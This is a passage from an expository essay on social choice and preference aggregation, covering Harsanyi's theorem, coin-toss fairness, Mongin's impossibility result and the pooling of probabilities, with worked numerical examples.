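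*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* criticises both of these alternatives for treating mirror-image preferences differently. Suppose one member likes most options and finds a few terrible, while another dislikes most options and finds a few wonderful. Sepielli's method stretches the first member's scale, because that member's average utility is close to the best, and Sen's stretches the second member's scale. Equalising ranges treats the two alike, but it ignores everything between the best and the worst. As a result, a member whose utilities all lie near the best or the worst has more influence than a member who puts most options in the middle.

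The article's example concerns moral theories, which raise the same problem of comparison. Sophie is 99% confident in a version of utilitarianism whose best and worst outcomes are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony. She is 1% confident in a theory that forbids all lying. If both theories have the same range, a lie is as bad under the second as ten billion lives of agony are under the first. She should then not lie to a murderer at her door, even to save her family.

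The article recommends equalising the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. It also discusses equalising the average gap between two options or the average distance from the median. The next table shows the results of each method for the four options in the example, with Ann's weight set to 1.

| What the group makes equal | Ben's weight | Cal's weight | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
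| Range | 1.11 | 1.82 | Q |
| Total above the worst option | 1.05 | 1.95 | Q |
| Gap between best and average | 1.19 | 1.68 | P |
| Variance | 1.10 | 1.42 | P |
| Average gap between two options | 1.11 | 1.45 | P |
| Average distance from the median | 1.11 | 1.05 | P |

Cal's utilities are all near the ends of Cal's range, at 0, 5, 50 and 55, whereas Ann's and Ben's utilities for Q and R are near the middle of theirs. Cal therefore gets less weight when the group equalises the variance than when it equalises the range.

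The article formalises "equal say" in two ways. It finds reasonable axioms that lead to equal variance under both, but finds axioms that lead to equal ranges under only one. Its preference for variance is tentative. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by a researcher who worked on the problem with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, expresses more doubt and describes the search as in a certain sense a failure.

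Variance also depends on how the group counts options. If the group lists R twice, as two trivially different versions, Cal's weight falls from 1.42 to 1.27, though nobody's range changes. The article's remedy is to weight each option by the probability the decision-maker would give it before learning anything about the world. The group's members would have to agree on those probabilities, which may be no easier than agreeing on the weights for their utilities.

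### Looking for a common unit

Money sometimes provides a unit directly. If everyone's utility is their money plus some function of other things, an extra dollar raises each person's utility by 1. Caradonna and Raines generalise the dollar to what they call a virtual commodity. This is a way of changing any option by an amount t, such that adding nothing changes nothing, and adding one amount and then another is the same as adding their total at once. It need not be a physical good. If φₜ(x) is option x with t units added, the commodity is a unit for a utility function u when

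u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

wherever the change is feasible. Members' utilities are comparable if one virtual commodity is a unit for all of them, and the earlier argument from Arrow's conditions to the unweighted sum then applies.

For lotteries, the commodity can be a shift of probability. In the next table, we move one percentage point of probability from S to one of the plans. Each member's weight is 1 divided by that member's gain from the shift, so the shift counts as one unit for everyone.

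| Probability moves from S to | Ann's gain | Ben's gain | Cal's gain | Cal's weight if Ann's is 1 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1 | P |
| Q | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.2 | P |
| P | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 20 | R |

Any shift that benefits all three members is a valid unit, so the method permits very different weights for Cal. It can also reproduce relative utilitarianism. When everyone has the same best and worst prizes, as with sums of money, Caradonna and Raines obtain that rule by using a shift of probability from the worst prize to the best as the unit. Ann, Ben and Cal have different favourites, so they need a more complicated shift, which few groups would think of as a natural unit. For every 71 parts of probability moved, 55 come from Q and 16 from S, while 11 go to P and 60 to R.

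A different kind of commodity multiplies the chance of every outcome except S by a common factor. Each member's utility, measured from S, rises by the same proportion, so its logarithm rises by the same amount. Adding the logarithms ranks options by the product of the utilities, the form Nash used, and puts Q first.

Caradonna and Raines prove that, for sufficiently rich profiles, the only common units are these two kinds and their combinations. One combination adds a constant to each member's utility and then multiplies the results. If the constant is 100 for everyone, P wins. With four options, their richness condition requires at least four members, one of whom has a utility function that combines those of three others, with none of the three left out.

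This partly answers Weymark's objection that vNM utilities are an arbitrary choice. In a rich group, vNM utilities and their logarithms have a common unit, but their cubes do not. Caradonna and Raines do not claim that the unit measures how happy anyone is, and they accept that choosing between several valid units requires further economic or ethical reasons. A group has no common unit if two of its members have exactly opposed preferences, because no change benefits both.

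### When an extra option changes the weights

Suppose somebody proposes a fourth plan, T, which gives Cal 110 and leaves Ann and Ben at 0. Cal's best option is now worth 110 instead of 55, so relative utilitarianism halves Cal's weight. The sums become 204.5 for P, 172.1 for Q, 166.1 for R and 100 for T. T has no chance of winning, but adding it makes P win instead of Q, although nobody has changed their mind about either. Ann therefore has a good reason to propose T, even though she would get nothing from it.

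Even an option that nobody wants can have this effect. If a plan that gives Ann −100 and leaves Ben and Cal at 0 replaces T, then R wins. The new plan is worse for everyone than P, Q and R, but it doubles Ann's range. Arrow criticised the rule in 1951 for its sensitivity to such options and called it "extremely unsatisfactory".

Gonczarowski and Segev (2024), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, avoid this problem by measuring each member's range over the Pareto frontier only. They derive the method from six axioms, which also give a measure of how far each option falls short of the best one, namely the average loss per member in rescaled utility. Without T, the ranges on the frontier are 45 for Ann, 35 for Ben and 50 for Cal, and the losses are 0 for P, 0.28 for Q and 0.33 for R. The plan that hurts Ann does not affect these figures, because it is not on the frontier. T is on the frontier and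 changes all three ranges, though P is still the best option in this case.

Rescaling separately for each decision also makes the group's decisions inconsistent with each other. If only P and Q are available, each member gives 1 to one of them and 0 to the other, so relative utilitarianism becomes majority voting and P wins. If R and S are also available, Q wins. Because the rule is majority voting when there are only two options, it can also produce cycles when the group considers options in pairs. *Statistical normalization methods* proves that every method of this kind produces cycles if it rescales for each decision. Such methods also cannot reflect that one decision matters more to a member than another.

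Peitler and Schlag reply that what else is available can legitimately matter. They borrow Sen's example of a dinner guest who politely leaves the last apple in the bowl but would take one if there were two. They argue that a fair share in bargaining depends on what the parties could achieve together, and that options somebody would reject in favour of no agreement should not count. T counts because neither Ann nor Ben is worse off than under S. If T left Ann even one unit worse off than S, it would be excluded and Q would win again.

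For public policy, Peitler and Schlag recommend measuring ranges over everything possible in the setting, not just the options currently available. In their example, a monopolist can charge students and adults different prices. Requiring a single price raises total consumer surplus from $71,250 to $82,500. But if a utility of 1 represents each group's surplus when the good sells at cost, a single price lowers the students' utility from 0.25 to about 0.06 and raises the adults' from 0.25 to about 0.33. With equally many students and adults, separate prices therefore give the larger sum of utilities. Fixing the setting also keeps a series of yes-or-no decisions consistent, because the scales do not change when the available options do.

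Deciding what belongs to the setting is difficult. Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner who may tailor the context to each decision can justify almost any choice. If Ann, Ben and Cal fix the setting before anyone proposes a plan, Ann can no longer gain by adding T to the menu. But they still have to decide whether T was possible all along, because they should choose P if it was and Q if it wasn't.

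## Deciding whether the group may prefer a coin toss

A weighted sum of members' utilities never ranks a lottery above its best possible outcome, whatever weights the group chooses. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that this is a defect, because a group can have good reason to prefer a coin toss to each of the toss's possible outcomes, even though that preference violates the independence axiom.

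### Diamond's case

Suppose Ann and Ben both want something that only one of them can have. On a common scale, having it is worth 1 to each and going without is worth 0. The group can give it to Ann, give it to Ben, or toss a coin. With equal weights, the expected sum is 1 in every case, so a group that adds utilities is indifferent. Diamond thought the toss was better than giving it to Ann outright, because the toss gives Ben a "fair shake".

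Many people share this view. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, recall that after a shipwreck in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial held that the crew should have drawn lots. He also thought lots guard against partiality, but that is a separate argument, since a group could use a lottery to prevent corruption without valuing the toss itself.

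To see where Diamond's preference violates independence, compare two coin tosses:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss | Ann gets the good | Ann gets the good |
| Second toss | Ann gets the good | Ben gets the good |

The tosses differ only on tails. A group that treats Ann and Ben alike is indifferent between the two prizes there, so by independence it must be indifferent between the tosses. But the first toss gives the good to Ann either way, while the second is the fair toss that Diamond prefers. For him, Ben's claim is stronger if the coin lands tails, because Ann would have won on heads. In the earlier example of tea and coffee, the water on heads gave no such reason to change the choice on tails.

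Allowing Diamond's preference requires giving up more than independence. Mongin and Pivato point out that the preference also conflicts with a weaker principle, statewise dominance. This principle ranks one prospect at least as high as another if its result is at least as good however the coin lands. Since (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good, the fair toss can be no better than giving the good to Ann.

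### Equal chances and equal results

Diamond cares about equality ex ante, before anyone knows how the coin lands. Other egalitarians care about equality ex post, once the result is known. They see no improvement in Diamond's toss, because one person still ends up with everything.

A second case separates the two concerns. One toss gives Ann and Ben utilities of (1, 0) on heads and (0, 1) on tails. Another gives (1, 1) on heads and (0, 0) on tails, so either both get the good or neither does. Ann and Ben each have an expected utility of 0.5 under both tosses, so Pareto indifference requires the group to be indifferent between them, as it did with the two fruit tosses in the proof of Harsanyi's theorem. But an ex post egalitarian prefers the second toss, because it never leaves one person better off than the other.

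The two kinds of equality can also favour opposite choices. In an example by the legal scholars Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico, one option gives two people 3 and 1 for certain, and the other tosses a coin between (4, 0) and (0, 4). The toss gives each person an expectation of 2, but either result is more unequal than 3 and 1. Adler and Sanchirico favour equality ex post.

### Rules that value equal chances

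Epstein and Segal keep strong Pareto and continuity but replace the group's independence axiom with two others:

- Mixture symmetry: if the group is indifferent between two lotteries, it is also indifferent between mixing them in the proportions 1/3 to 2/3 and 2/3 to 1/3, and likewise for any other proportions.
- Randomisation preference: if the group is indifferent between two lotteries but one member prefers the first and another prefers the second, an even mixture is better than either.

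They prove that the group must then rank lotteries by a quadratic formula,

W = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼUᵢUⱼ + Σᵢ bᵢUᵢ,

where Uᵢ is member i's expected utility. The coefficients must make W rise with each member's expected utility and make a mixture of two tied lotteries better than either, unless every member is indifferent between them. A quadratic fits mixture symmetry because its graph between two tied lotteries is a parabola, which is symmetric about the midpoint.

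For Ann and Ben, a simple case is

W = k(U₁² + U₂²) + 2U₁U₂,

with k between 0 and 1. If k is 0.5, giving the good to Ann scores 0.5 and the toss scores 0.75. At k = 1, W is the square of the sum and the preference for tossing disappears, while at k = 0 the rule ranks lotteries by the Nash product.

Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2009), in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, give a different formula for Harsanyi's impartial observer, who values a lottery p at

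V(p) = z₁φ₁(U₁(p)) + … + zₙφₙ(Uₙ(p)),

where zᵢ is the chance of being member i and each φᵢ is an increasing function. This is called generalised utilitarianism. If the φ's are concave, meaning that they flatten as utility rises, the observer favours equal expectations. Grant and colleagues show that the φ's are concave exactly when the observer prefers real chances in life to imagined chances of having been born as somebody else. Harsanyi treated these as equivalent. The φ's can also differ between members, which lets the observer take account of who is more comfortable with risk.

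To obtain this formula, the observer applies independence to lotteries over identities and accepts each member's own preferences over outcomes. Because the observer does not apply independence directly to lotteries over outcomes, the observer can prefer a coin toss.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal have their original utilities, and the group scores each option by adding the square roots of their expected utilities. P scores 21.7, Q scores 22.6 and R scores 22.2. A lottery with a 42% chance of P and a 58% chance of Q gives the three members expected utilities of 76.8, 72.6 and 31.1, so it scores 22.9. The group therefore prefers this lottery to Q for certain, even though the lottery can only result in P or Q and the group ranks P below Q.

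Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, considers this kind of result worse than an ordinary violation of expected utility. He imagines a change in the climate that will benefit either the high latitudes or the low ones and harm the rest. Either way, the final distribution will be much worse than it would have been without the change. If everyone's expected utility stays the same, a group that considers only its members' expected utilities will judge the change harmless, even though it is certain to regret the result.

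Neither the quadratic formula nor generalised utilitarianism helps with the second case. Both depend only on the members' expected utilities, so they give the same value to a toss that one person wins and a toss that both win or both lose.

### A rule that values equal results

One ex post approach applies a concave function to each member's final utility, adds the results, and takes the expected value. This can make the group too cautious even when there is no inequality. Suppose the group can either give Ann and Ben a utility of 0.4 each for certain or toss a fair coin that gives them both 1 or both 0. Both prefer the toss, which gives each an expected utility of 0.5, and they end up equal either way. But if the concave function is the square root, the certain option scores 1.26 and the toss only 1.

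Fleurbaey avoids this problem by converting each outcome into its equally distributed equivalent. This is the utility level e that would be exactly as good for the group, if everyone had it, as the actual distribution. One version is

e(u₁, …, uₙ) = φ⁻¹((φ(u₁) + … + φ(uₙ))/n),

and the group maximises the expected value of e. If φ is the square root, the outcome (1, 0) is as good as 0.25 each. An outcome of (1, 1) has an equivalent of 1, so the group is no more cautious than its members when they share the same fate.

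His argument for this rule requires dominance and two limited Pareto conditions. The group must respect a unanimous preference when no one faces any risk, and also when everyone faces the same risk and will be equal whatever happens. Leaving aside technicalities about continuity, the proof has two steps:

1. For each way the uncertainty could be resolved, replace the members' utilities with their equally distributed equivalent. By dominance, the new prospect is as good as the old one.
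2. Everyone now faces the same risk, so the group must rank such prospects by the members' common expected utility, which is the expected value of e.

The next table compares the rules. Its last row uses a compromise that Elchanan Ben-Porath, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1997, in which the group computes several weighted averages of utility across members and states and keeps the smallest. The four sets of weights used here are an illustration from Mongin and Pivato.

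| Rule | Ann gets the good | Toss for the good | Both or neither | 0.4 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Quadratic, k = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Average square root of expected utility | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Expected equivalent, with square roots | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Smallest weighted average | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The expected equivalent handles the second case as an ex post egalitarian would, but it does not meet Diamond's objection. It also ranks 0.4 each above a coin toss for the good, although Ann and Ben would both rather toss. Fleurbaey defends this ranking by arguing that they agree only because they do not know who will lose. The group already knows that one of them will have 1 and the other 0, and the loser, if informed, would choose 0.4. This defence is reasonable for a government but less convincing for an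 agent acting for Ann and Ben, who understand the odds.

The compromise in the last row favours both equal chances and equal results, but Mongin and Pivato find it unclear how a group should choose the sets of weights. Fleurbaey also objects that mixing the two approaches combines their drawbacks.

His own rule has another drawback: a decision can depend on the utilities of people it does not affect. Suppose Ann can have a utility of 2 for certain or an even chance of 5 or 0, while Ben has 2 in any case. Ann prefers the gamble. With square roots, the group values the gamble at 1.92 and the certain option at 2, so it refuses the gamble. If Ben had 0 in any case, the group would value the gamble at 0.625 and the certain option at 0.5, so it would accept. The unaffected people could include the dead, so a decision about future risks could depend on how well past generations lived.

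We could require the group to respect the preferences of a subgroup whose members all face the same risk when everyone else's utility is certain and unaffected. Fleurbaey proves that this requirement, together with dominance, leads back to a weighted sum of expected utilities. Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2011), in *Equally-Distributed Equivalent Utility, Ex Post Egalitarianism and Utilitarianism*, similarly show that with at least three members and sufficiently varied preferences, an impartial observer who satisfies both the axioms for generalised utilitarianism and those for the expected equivalent must be utilitarian. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) also uses dominance conditions to derive a generalised form of the expected total when population size can vary.

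### Harsanyi's reply and the second toss

Harsanyi answered Diamond in 1975 by arguing that a group should meet the same standards of rationality as an individual. Sen replied that this assumes the point in dispute, that those standards include independence. Harsanyi also argued that a toss is unnecessary because our genes and circumstances already result from a "great biological lottery", and he saw no reason why an official lottery should be fairer.

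Epstein and Segal accept that nature's lottery can replace an artificial one, but they maintain that randomising has value. Suppose organ transplants were free and riskless. When somebody's organ failed, the group could leave that person to bear the loss or force a randomly chosen person to swap organs with the patient. They note that a group that adds utilities would be indifferent between these policies. On their account, the group can reject the forced swap because people no longer have equal claims to healthy organs once nature's lottery has taken place.

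A more serious difficulty is that the group seems to need a second toss. If tossing is better than giving Ann the good, then after Ann wins, the group faces the same choice again. For the same reason, it would toss again after every toss and never hand over the good.

Epstein and Segal reply that the group should evaluate the whole plan, including the branch that did not occur. If the group accepts the first result, each person's overall chance is 1/2, and the quadratic rule with k = 0.5 gives a score of 0.75. If it tosses again whenever Ann wins, Ann's overall chance falls to 1/4, Ben's rises to 3/4, and the score is only 0.69. The group therefore stops after one toss. This answers the objection, but it requires the group to remember earlier lotteries and decide when its plan began. Their theory does not specify the starting point, which matters if nature's lottery counts as the first toss.

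### Including the procedure in the outcome

The philosopher John Broome defends independence by describing outcomes in more detail. He treats "Ann gets the good after a fair toss" and "Ann gets the good because the group picked her" as different outcomes. Suppose losing a fair toss is worth 0.2 to either person, because they had a chance, while being passed over is worth 0. Total utility is then 1.2 with the toss and 1 if the group gives the good to Ann directly, so the group prefers the toss. This preference satisfies independence because neither result of the toss is an outcome the group could have chosen without tossing.

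The extra 0.2 has to represent something that the members value. If Ann and Ben care only about their chances of getting the good, a group that adds a bonus for fairness violates Pareto indifference, just as the traditionalist group did with its bonus for plan R. Defenders of independence also have to say which differences in procedure count as differences in outcome, because if every difference counts, no pattern of choices can violate the axiom.

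Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015), in *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, put the procedure into the formula explicitly. In one of their examples, the group replaces a member's final utility u with

λu + (1 − λ)E(u),

where E(u) is the member's expected utility beforehand and λ is between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.5, the winner of a fair toss has 0.75 and the loser 0.25. Adding square roots gives 1.37 for the toss, whichever way it lands, and 1 for giving the good to Ann. The group can therefore prefer the toss without violating dominance.

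But the toss in which both win or both lose also scores 1.37, so this version still ignores ex post inequality. Fleurbaey and colleagues conclude that a group giving priority to its worst-off members must have at least one of three faults: it is irrational, it overrules its members' preferences about risk, or it lets unaffected people influence the decision.

### Keeping an earlier agreement

The AI researcher Scott Garrabrant rejects independence for groups because of what members may owe each other. In his example, Alice would like to live in Atlanta and her husband Bob in Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston if these were the only options. But Bob has an 80% chance of getting a job in California, and moving there would be much better than Boston for him but no better for Alice. They agree to move to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he does not.

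Adding the same 80% chance of California to both options has reversed the couple's ranking of Atlanta and Boston, which violates independence. Garrabrant argues that this does not let someone exploit them by waiting until Bob misses the job and then charging them a penny to switch to Boston. They would refuse, because Atlanta is part of a fair agreement that had already given Bob a good chance of California. Bob might do better to take Boston and compensate Alice, but the example assumes that he has no efficient way to compensate her.

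One reply is that the couple's utility can depend on the facts behind their agreement. They could rank Atlanta above Boston if Bob has just missed a job in California, and below it if there was never a job. As with Broome's proposal, the outcomes in the two cases then differ, so the couple satisfy independence.

We can also describe the agreement as a choice of weights. Suppose Bob's utilities are 0 for Atlanta, 0.5 for Boston and 1 for California, and Alice's are 0.3, 0 and 0. With equal weights, Boston beats Atlanta by 0.5 to 0.3. If Alice's weight is 2, Atlanta scores 0.6, Boston 0.5 and California 1. A machine with these weights would carry out the couple's plan and satisfy independence throughout. The violation appears only when we compare this plan with what they would have done without the job, when Alice's weight was 1. So the couple need to decide whether the prospect of California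 justifies a larger weight for Alice, but they can do this before they build the machine.

Sometimes members will agree to share a machine only if they can toss a coin first. The computer engineer Wei Dai imagined two AIs, one that wants at least 60% of the accessible universe turned into paperclips and another that wants at least 60% turned into staples. A successor that adds their utilities would pursue whichever goal was slightly more likely to succeed, so the other AI would refuse to merge. They could instead toss a coin they both trust and build a successor that pursues only the winner's goal. The successor would satisfy independence, even though its makers preferred the toss to either result.

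## Combining members who disagree about probabilities

Wei Dai's two AIs could settle their dispute with a coin because both agreed on its odds. Most decisions depend on questions such as whether a plan will get a permit or a medicine will work, and the members may disagree about the chances. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't cover such disagreements, since it assumes that everyone accepts the same probabilities.

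### Savage's framework

The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 how an agent can maximise expected utility without being given probabilities. His theory starts from a set of states of the world, exactly one of which is true, and a set of consequences. A prospect assigns a consequence to each state, as in "P if the permit arrives, R if it doesn't".

Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among prospects satisfy seven axioms, the agent maximises expected utility for some probability distribution over the states and some utility function over the consequences. As with lotteries, we can change the unit and zero of the utility function, but the probabilities are unique. They are called subjective because they describe the agent's own beliefs. Two agents who satisfy the axioms can have different probabilities.

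We can infer these beliefs from choices. Suppose a banana has utility 1 for Ann and a coconut has utility 0. Her expected utility for "a banana if it rains tomorrow, a coconut otherwise" is then her probability of rain. If she is indifferent between this prospect and a roulette bet that yields a banana with probability 0.7 and a coconut otherwise, she thinks rain is 70% likely.

Savage's sure-thing principle, which plays the role of the independence axiom, requires that an agent's ranking of two prospects depend only on their consequences in the states where those consequences differ. He also requires state independence, which means that the agent ranks consequences in the same order whichever state is true.

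### Mongin's impossibility theorem

Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, proved that Harsanyi's approach breaks down in this framework. For two members, Ann and Ben, the theorem assumes that:

- Ann and Ben each satisfy Savage's axioms.
- The group satisfies them too, so it has its own probabilities and its own utility function.
- The group satisfies Pareto indifference and strong Pareto for all prospects.
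- Ann and Ben rank at least one pair of prospects the same way.
- We cannot turn Ann's utility function into Ben's by changing its unit and zero, even if we also reverse its sign.

It follows that Ann and Ben have identical probabilities. If their beliefs and utilities both differ, no group evaluation meets these conditions. Requiring only weak Pareto leaves some evaluations possible, but they are dictatorial.

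A case with two states shows where the conflict arises. Let Ann's probability that the permit arrives be p, Ben's r and the group's q. Their utility functions over consequences are A, B and Z. Consider a prospect that gives x if the permit arrives and y if it doesn't. Mongin and Pivato explain that the first step is the same as in Harsanyi's theorem. The Pareto conditions make the group's expected utility a weighted sum of Ann's and Ben's, with positive weights a and b. Leaving out constants, this means

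qZ(x) + (1 − q)Z(y) = apA(x) + a(1 − p)A(y) + brB(x) + b(1 − r)B(y).

The group's side has two terms and the members' side has four. Since we can change x without changing y, the terms in x must match each other, and so must the terms in y:

qZ(x) = apA(x) + brB(x)

(1 − q)Z(y) = a(1 − p)A(y) + b(1 − r)B(y).

Both equations describe the same function Z, but the first combines A and B in the ratio ap to br, and the second in the ratio a(1 − p) to b(1 − r). Suppose the weights are equal, Ann thinks the permit is 80% likely and Ben thinks it is 20% likely. The group then has to count Ann's utility four times as heavily as Ben's if the permit arrives, and Ben's four times as heavily as Ann's if it doesn't. No single utility function can do both. If p and r differ, the equations can both hold only if Ann and Ben have the same utility function, so that the ratio doesn't matter, or if one of the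 weights is zero, which strong Pareto forbids.

Two familiar results are special cases of the same equation. If p, q and r are equal, they cancel, leaving Z = aA + bB, which is Harsanyi's sum. If A, B and Z are equal instead, the equation becomes q = ap + br, where a and b add up to 1. Statisticians call this weighted average of probabilities "linear pooling". With equal weights, it gives the permit a 50% chance.

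Larger groups have a few more ways to avoid this problem. Suppose Ann and Ben both think the permit is 80% likely, while Cal thinks it is 20% likely, and Cal's utility function is the sum of theirs. Adding the three expected utilities then gives the same ranking as Cal's utility function combined with a probability of 50%. But a group can hardly rely on its members' preferences being related in this way.

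Weakening Savage's axioms doesn't help much either. Mongin and Pivato report that the impossibility remains if statewise dominance replaces the sure-thing principle. Giving up state independence does remove the impossibility, because Z may then differ between the two states. This seems reasonable in some cases. If climate change had nearly destroyed life on earth, a group might no longer care how income was distributed. But without state independence, the group's preferences no longer determine a unique probability distribution, so we can't say what the group believes.

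### Spurious unanimity

The remaining assumption to question is the Pareto principle. Suppose Ann and Ben are considering a duel. Winning is worth 1 to each of them, losing is worth −2 and not fighting is worth 0. Each is 80% sure of winning, so each expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4 from the duel and prefers to fight. But their utilities will total −1 whoever wins. A group that adds their utilities with equal weights therefore prefers no duel, whatever probability it assigns to each of them winning, while strong Pareto requires it to prefer the duel because both members do.

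*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) introduced the duel. In that version the loss is 5 instead of 2, and the duellists are at least 85% sure of winning. Mongin diagnosed the problem in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), which he wrote in 1997. He calls unanimity spurious if the members have the same preference for conflicting reasons. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its richer neighbour. Some dislike the traditional way of life and expect the bridge to sweep it away, while the others want it to survive and expect that it will. Mongin argues that a group should base its preference on its members' reasons, and that conflicting reasons support no conclusion without a further principle to decide between them.

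Much smaller disagreements can have the same effect. If Cal's utilities are multiplied by 1.8 and added to Ann's and Ben's, the sums are 199 for P, 210 for Q and 209 for R. The members compare Q with a gamble that results in P if a permit arrives and R if it doesn't.

| | Probability of the permit | Expected utility of the gamble | Utility of Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 20% | 64 | 60 |
| Ben | 20% | 62 | 60 |
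| Cal | 5% | 94.5 | 90 |

All three prefer the gamble. Ann and Ben like the chance of P, and Cal is confident of getting R. Yet the gamble's expected sum lies between 199 and 209 whatever probability the group adopts, so a group that adds utilities prefers Q. If the members shared a belief, they could not all prefer the gamble, because Ben prefers it only if the chance of the permit is above 1 in 7, and Cal only if it is below 1 in 10.

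Mongin shows that such cases are common. In Savage's framework, if two members have different beliefs and rank some pair of consequences in opposite orders, they are spuriously unanimous about infinitely many pairs of prospects.

### Averaging beliefs and utilities separately

Gilboa and colleagues keep Savage's axioms for the group and restrict the Pareto condition. They call a prospect a lottery if all members agree on the probability of each of its possible outcomes. The restricted condition requires the group to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever all members are. The duel is not a lottery, so the condition doesn't apply to it.

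They prove that a group satisfies this condition exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. The weighted sum of utilities is expected, because Harsanyi's theorem applies directly to prospects whose probabilities everyone accepts. The condition also determines how the group's probabilities depend on its members', which is more surprising.

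The proof begins with an event that every member considers 50% likely. Suppose the group prefers x to y. Every member is indifferent between "x if the event happens, y otherwise" and "y if it happens, x otherwise", so the group must be too, which means that it also considers the event 50% likely. Gilboa and colleagues then show that the group's probability for any event depends only on the members' probabilities for it and changes at a constant rate as those change. As in the proof of Harsanyi's theorem, it must therefore be a weighted sum of them. The weights on beliefs add up to 1 and can differ from the weights on utilities, but ruling out negative weights of either kind requires a stronger condition.

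With equal weights, the group gives each duellist a 50% chance of winning and forbids the duel. Gilboa and colleagues make the weaker claim that the duellists' agreement is no reason for the group to favour the duel, which allows that the group may have other reasons to favour it.

Billot and Qu (2021), in *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, derive separate averages from a different restriction. As Kurata and Nakamura (2025) describe it in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, the group must respect a shared preference if every member would still have it after adopting any other member's probabilities. Ann's wish to fight fails this test because, with Ben's probabilities, her expected utility from fighting would be 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−2) = −1.4. But the condition does cover agreements between members whose beliefs differ too little to change their preferences,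 which the condition of Gilboa and colleagues excludes.

Neither result determines how large the weights should be. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism*, derives a complete rule that combines relative utilitarianism with an equal average of the members' beliefs. His main axiom requires that if a group is indifferent between two prospects, the preference of a new member who joins breaks the tie, provided that the group and the new member assign the same probabilities to the outcomes.

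He explains the proviso with an example. Suppose Ann considers the first of two states 90% likely and values the consequences a, b and c at 1, 0 and 0.9. Ben considers the second state 90% likely and values them at 0, 1 and 0.8. A prospect that gives a in the first state and b in the second is worth 0.9 to both. Ann is therefore indifferent between this prospect and c for certain, while Ben prefers the prospect. If Ben's preference broke the tie, they would choose the prospect. Brandl's rule gives the prospect a total of 1 and c a total of 1.7, so they choose c.

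A second axiom limits how much the group's ranking can depend on redundant prospects. A prospect is redundant if every member finds it exactly as good as some other available prospect. The remaining axioms require continuity and equal treatment of members, cover groups with one member, and prevent any member from imposing their beliefs on everyone else. Without the equal treatment axiom, each member has one weight for their beliefs and another for their utilities, and these weights can differ between members.

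### When an average is the wrong belief

All of these rules average probabilities, which can produce bad beliefs if the members have different information. In Mongin's example, few of the balls in an urn are white, say 5%. Ann and Ben each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. The group wants to know whether the number of white balls drawn is even, counting zero as even. Before the draws, an even number is about 90% likely.

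Suppose Ann and Ben each report a probability of 5%. Each must have drawn a white ball and concluded that the other probably drew a black one. Anyone who knows how the draws worked can therefore be certain that the number is even. But the average of their reports is 5%, and because Ann and Ben agree on the probabilities, the condition of Gilboa and colleagues requires the group to bet on an odd number. Mongin and Pivato use a similar example against that condition, and the problem is now known as complementary ignorance.

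The problem disappears if Ann and Ben tell each other their probabilities. Each can then infer that the other drew a white ball, and both will say that an even number is certain. Mongin suspects that a single exchange would not be enough in more complicated cases.

Even when everyone sees the same evidence, linear pooling can also give different results depending on whether the group averages before or after updating. Suppose Ann thinks a permit is 80% likely and Ben thinks it is 20% likely, so the average is 50%. They then receive a letter that is four times as likely if the permit is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes's rule, Ann moves to 94% and Ben to 50%, and their new average is 72%. If the group had instead updated its original 50% average on the letter, it would have reached 80%.

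Franz Dietrich avoided this discrepancy in a 2021 theorem on what he calls fully Bayesian aggregation. The group still adds its members' utilities, but it takes a weighted geometric average of their probabilities for each state and rescales the results to add up to 1. With equal weights, Ann and Ben's combined probability moves from 50% to 80%, whether they average before or after reading the letter. The geometric average also solves the urn problem if we apply it to the possible pairs of draws, because Ann has ruled out every pair in which her draw is black and Ben has ruled out every pair in which his is.

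Its weakness is that if any member with a positive weight gives a state probability zero, even by mistake, the group must too. Both kinds of average also underuse independent evidence. If Ann and Ben both started at 50% and each then read a different letter like the one above, they would both now be at 80%. Together the letters justify 94%, but either average would still be 80%.

### Separating beliefs from utilities

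Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, conclude that one theorem should not settle both how to weigh the members' utilities and what to believe. The first question is ethical, while the second is about evidence and its best answer varies with the circumstances.

Their solution uses an idea that the mathematician Henri Poincaré applied to roulette in 1912. For example, suppose a pointer will stop somewhere between 0 and 1. Ann thinks high numbers are more likely, and her probability density rises in a straight line from zero. Ben's density is the mirror image of hers. Ann gives a 45% chance that the first decimal digit will be even, and Ben gives 55%. For the second digit, the figures are 49.5% and 50.5%, and for the third, 49.95% and 50.05%. So they nearly agree about whether later digits will be even, although they disagree about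 where the pointer will stop.

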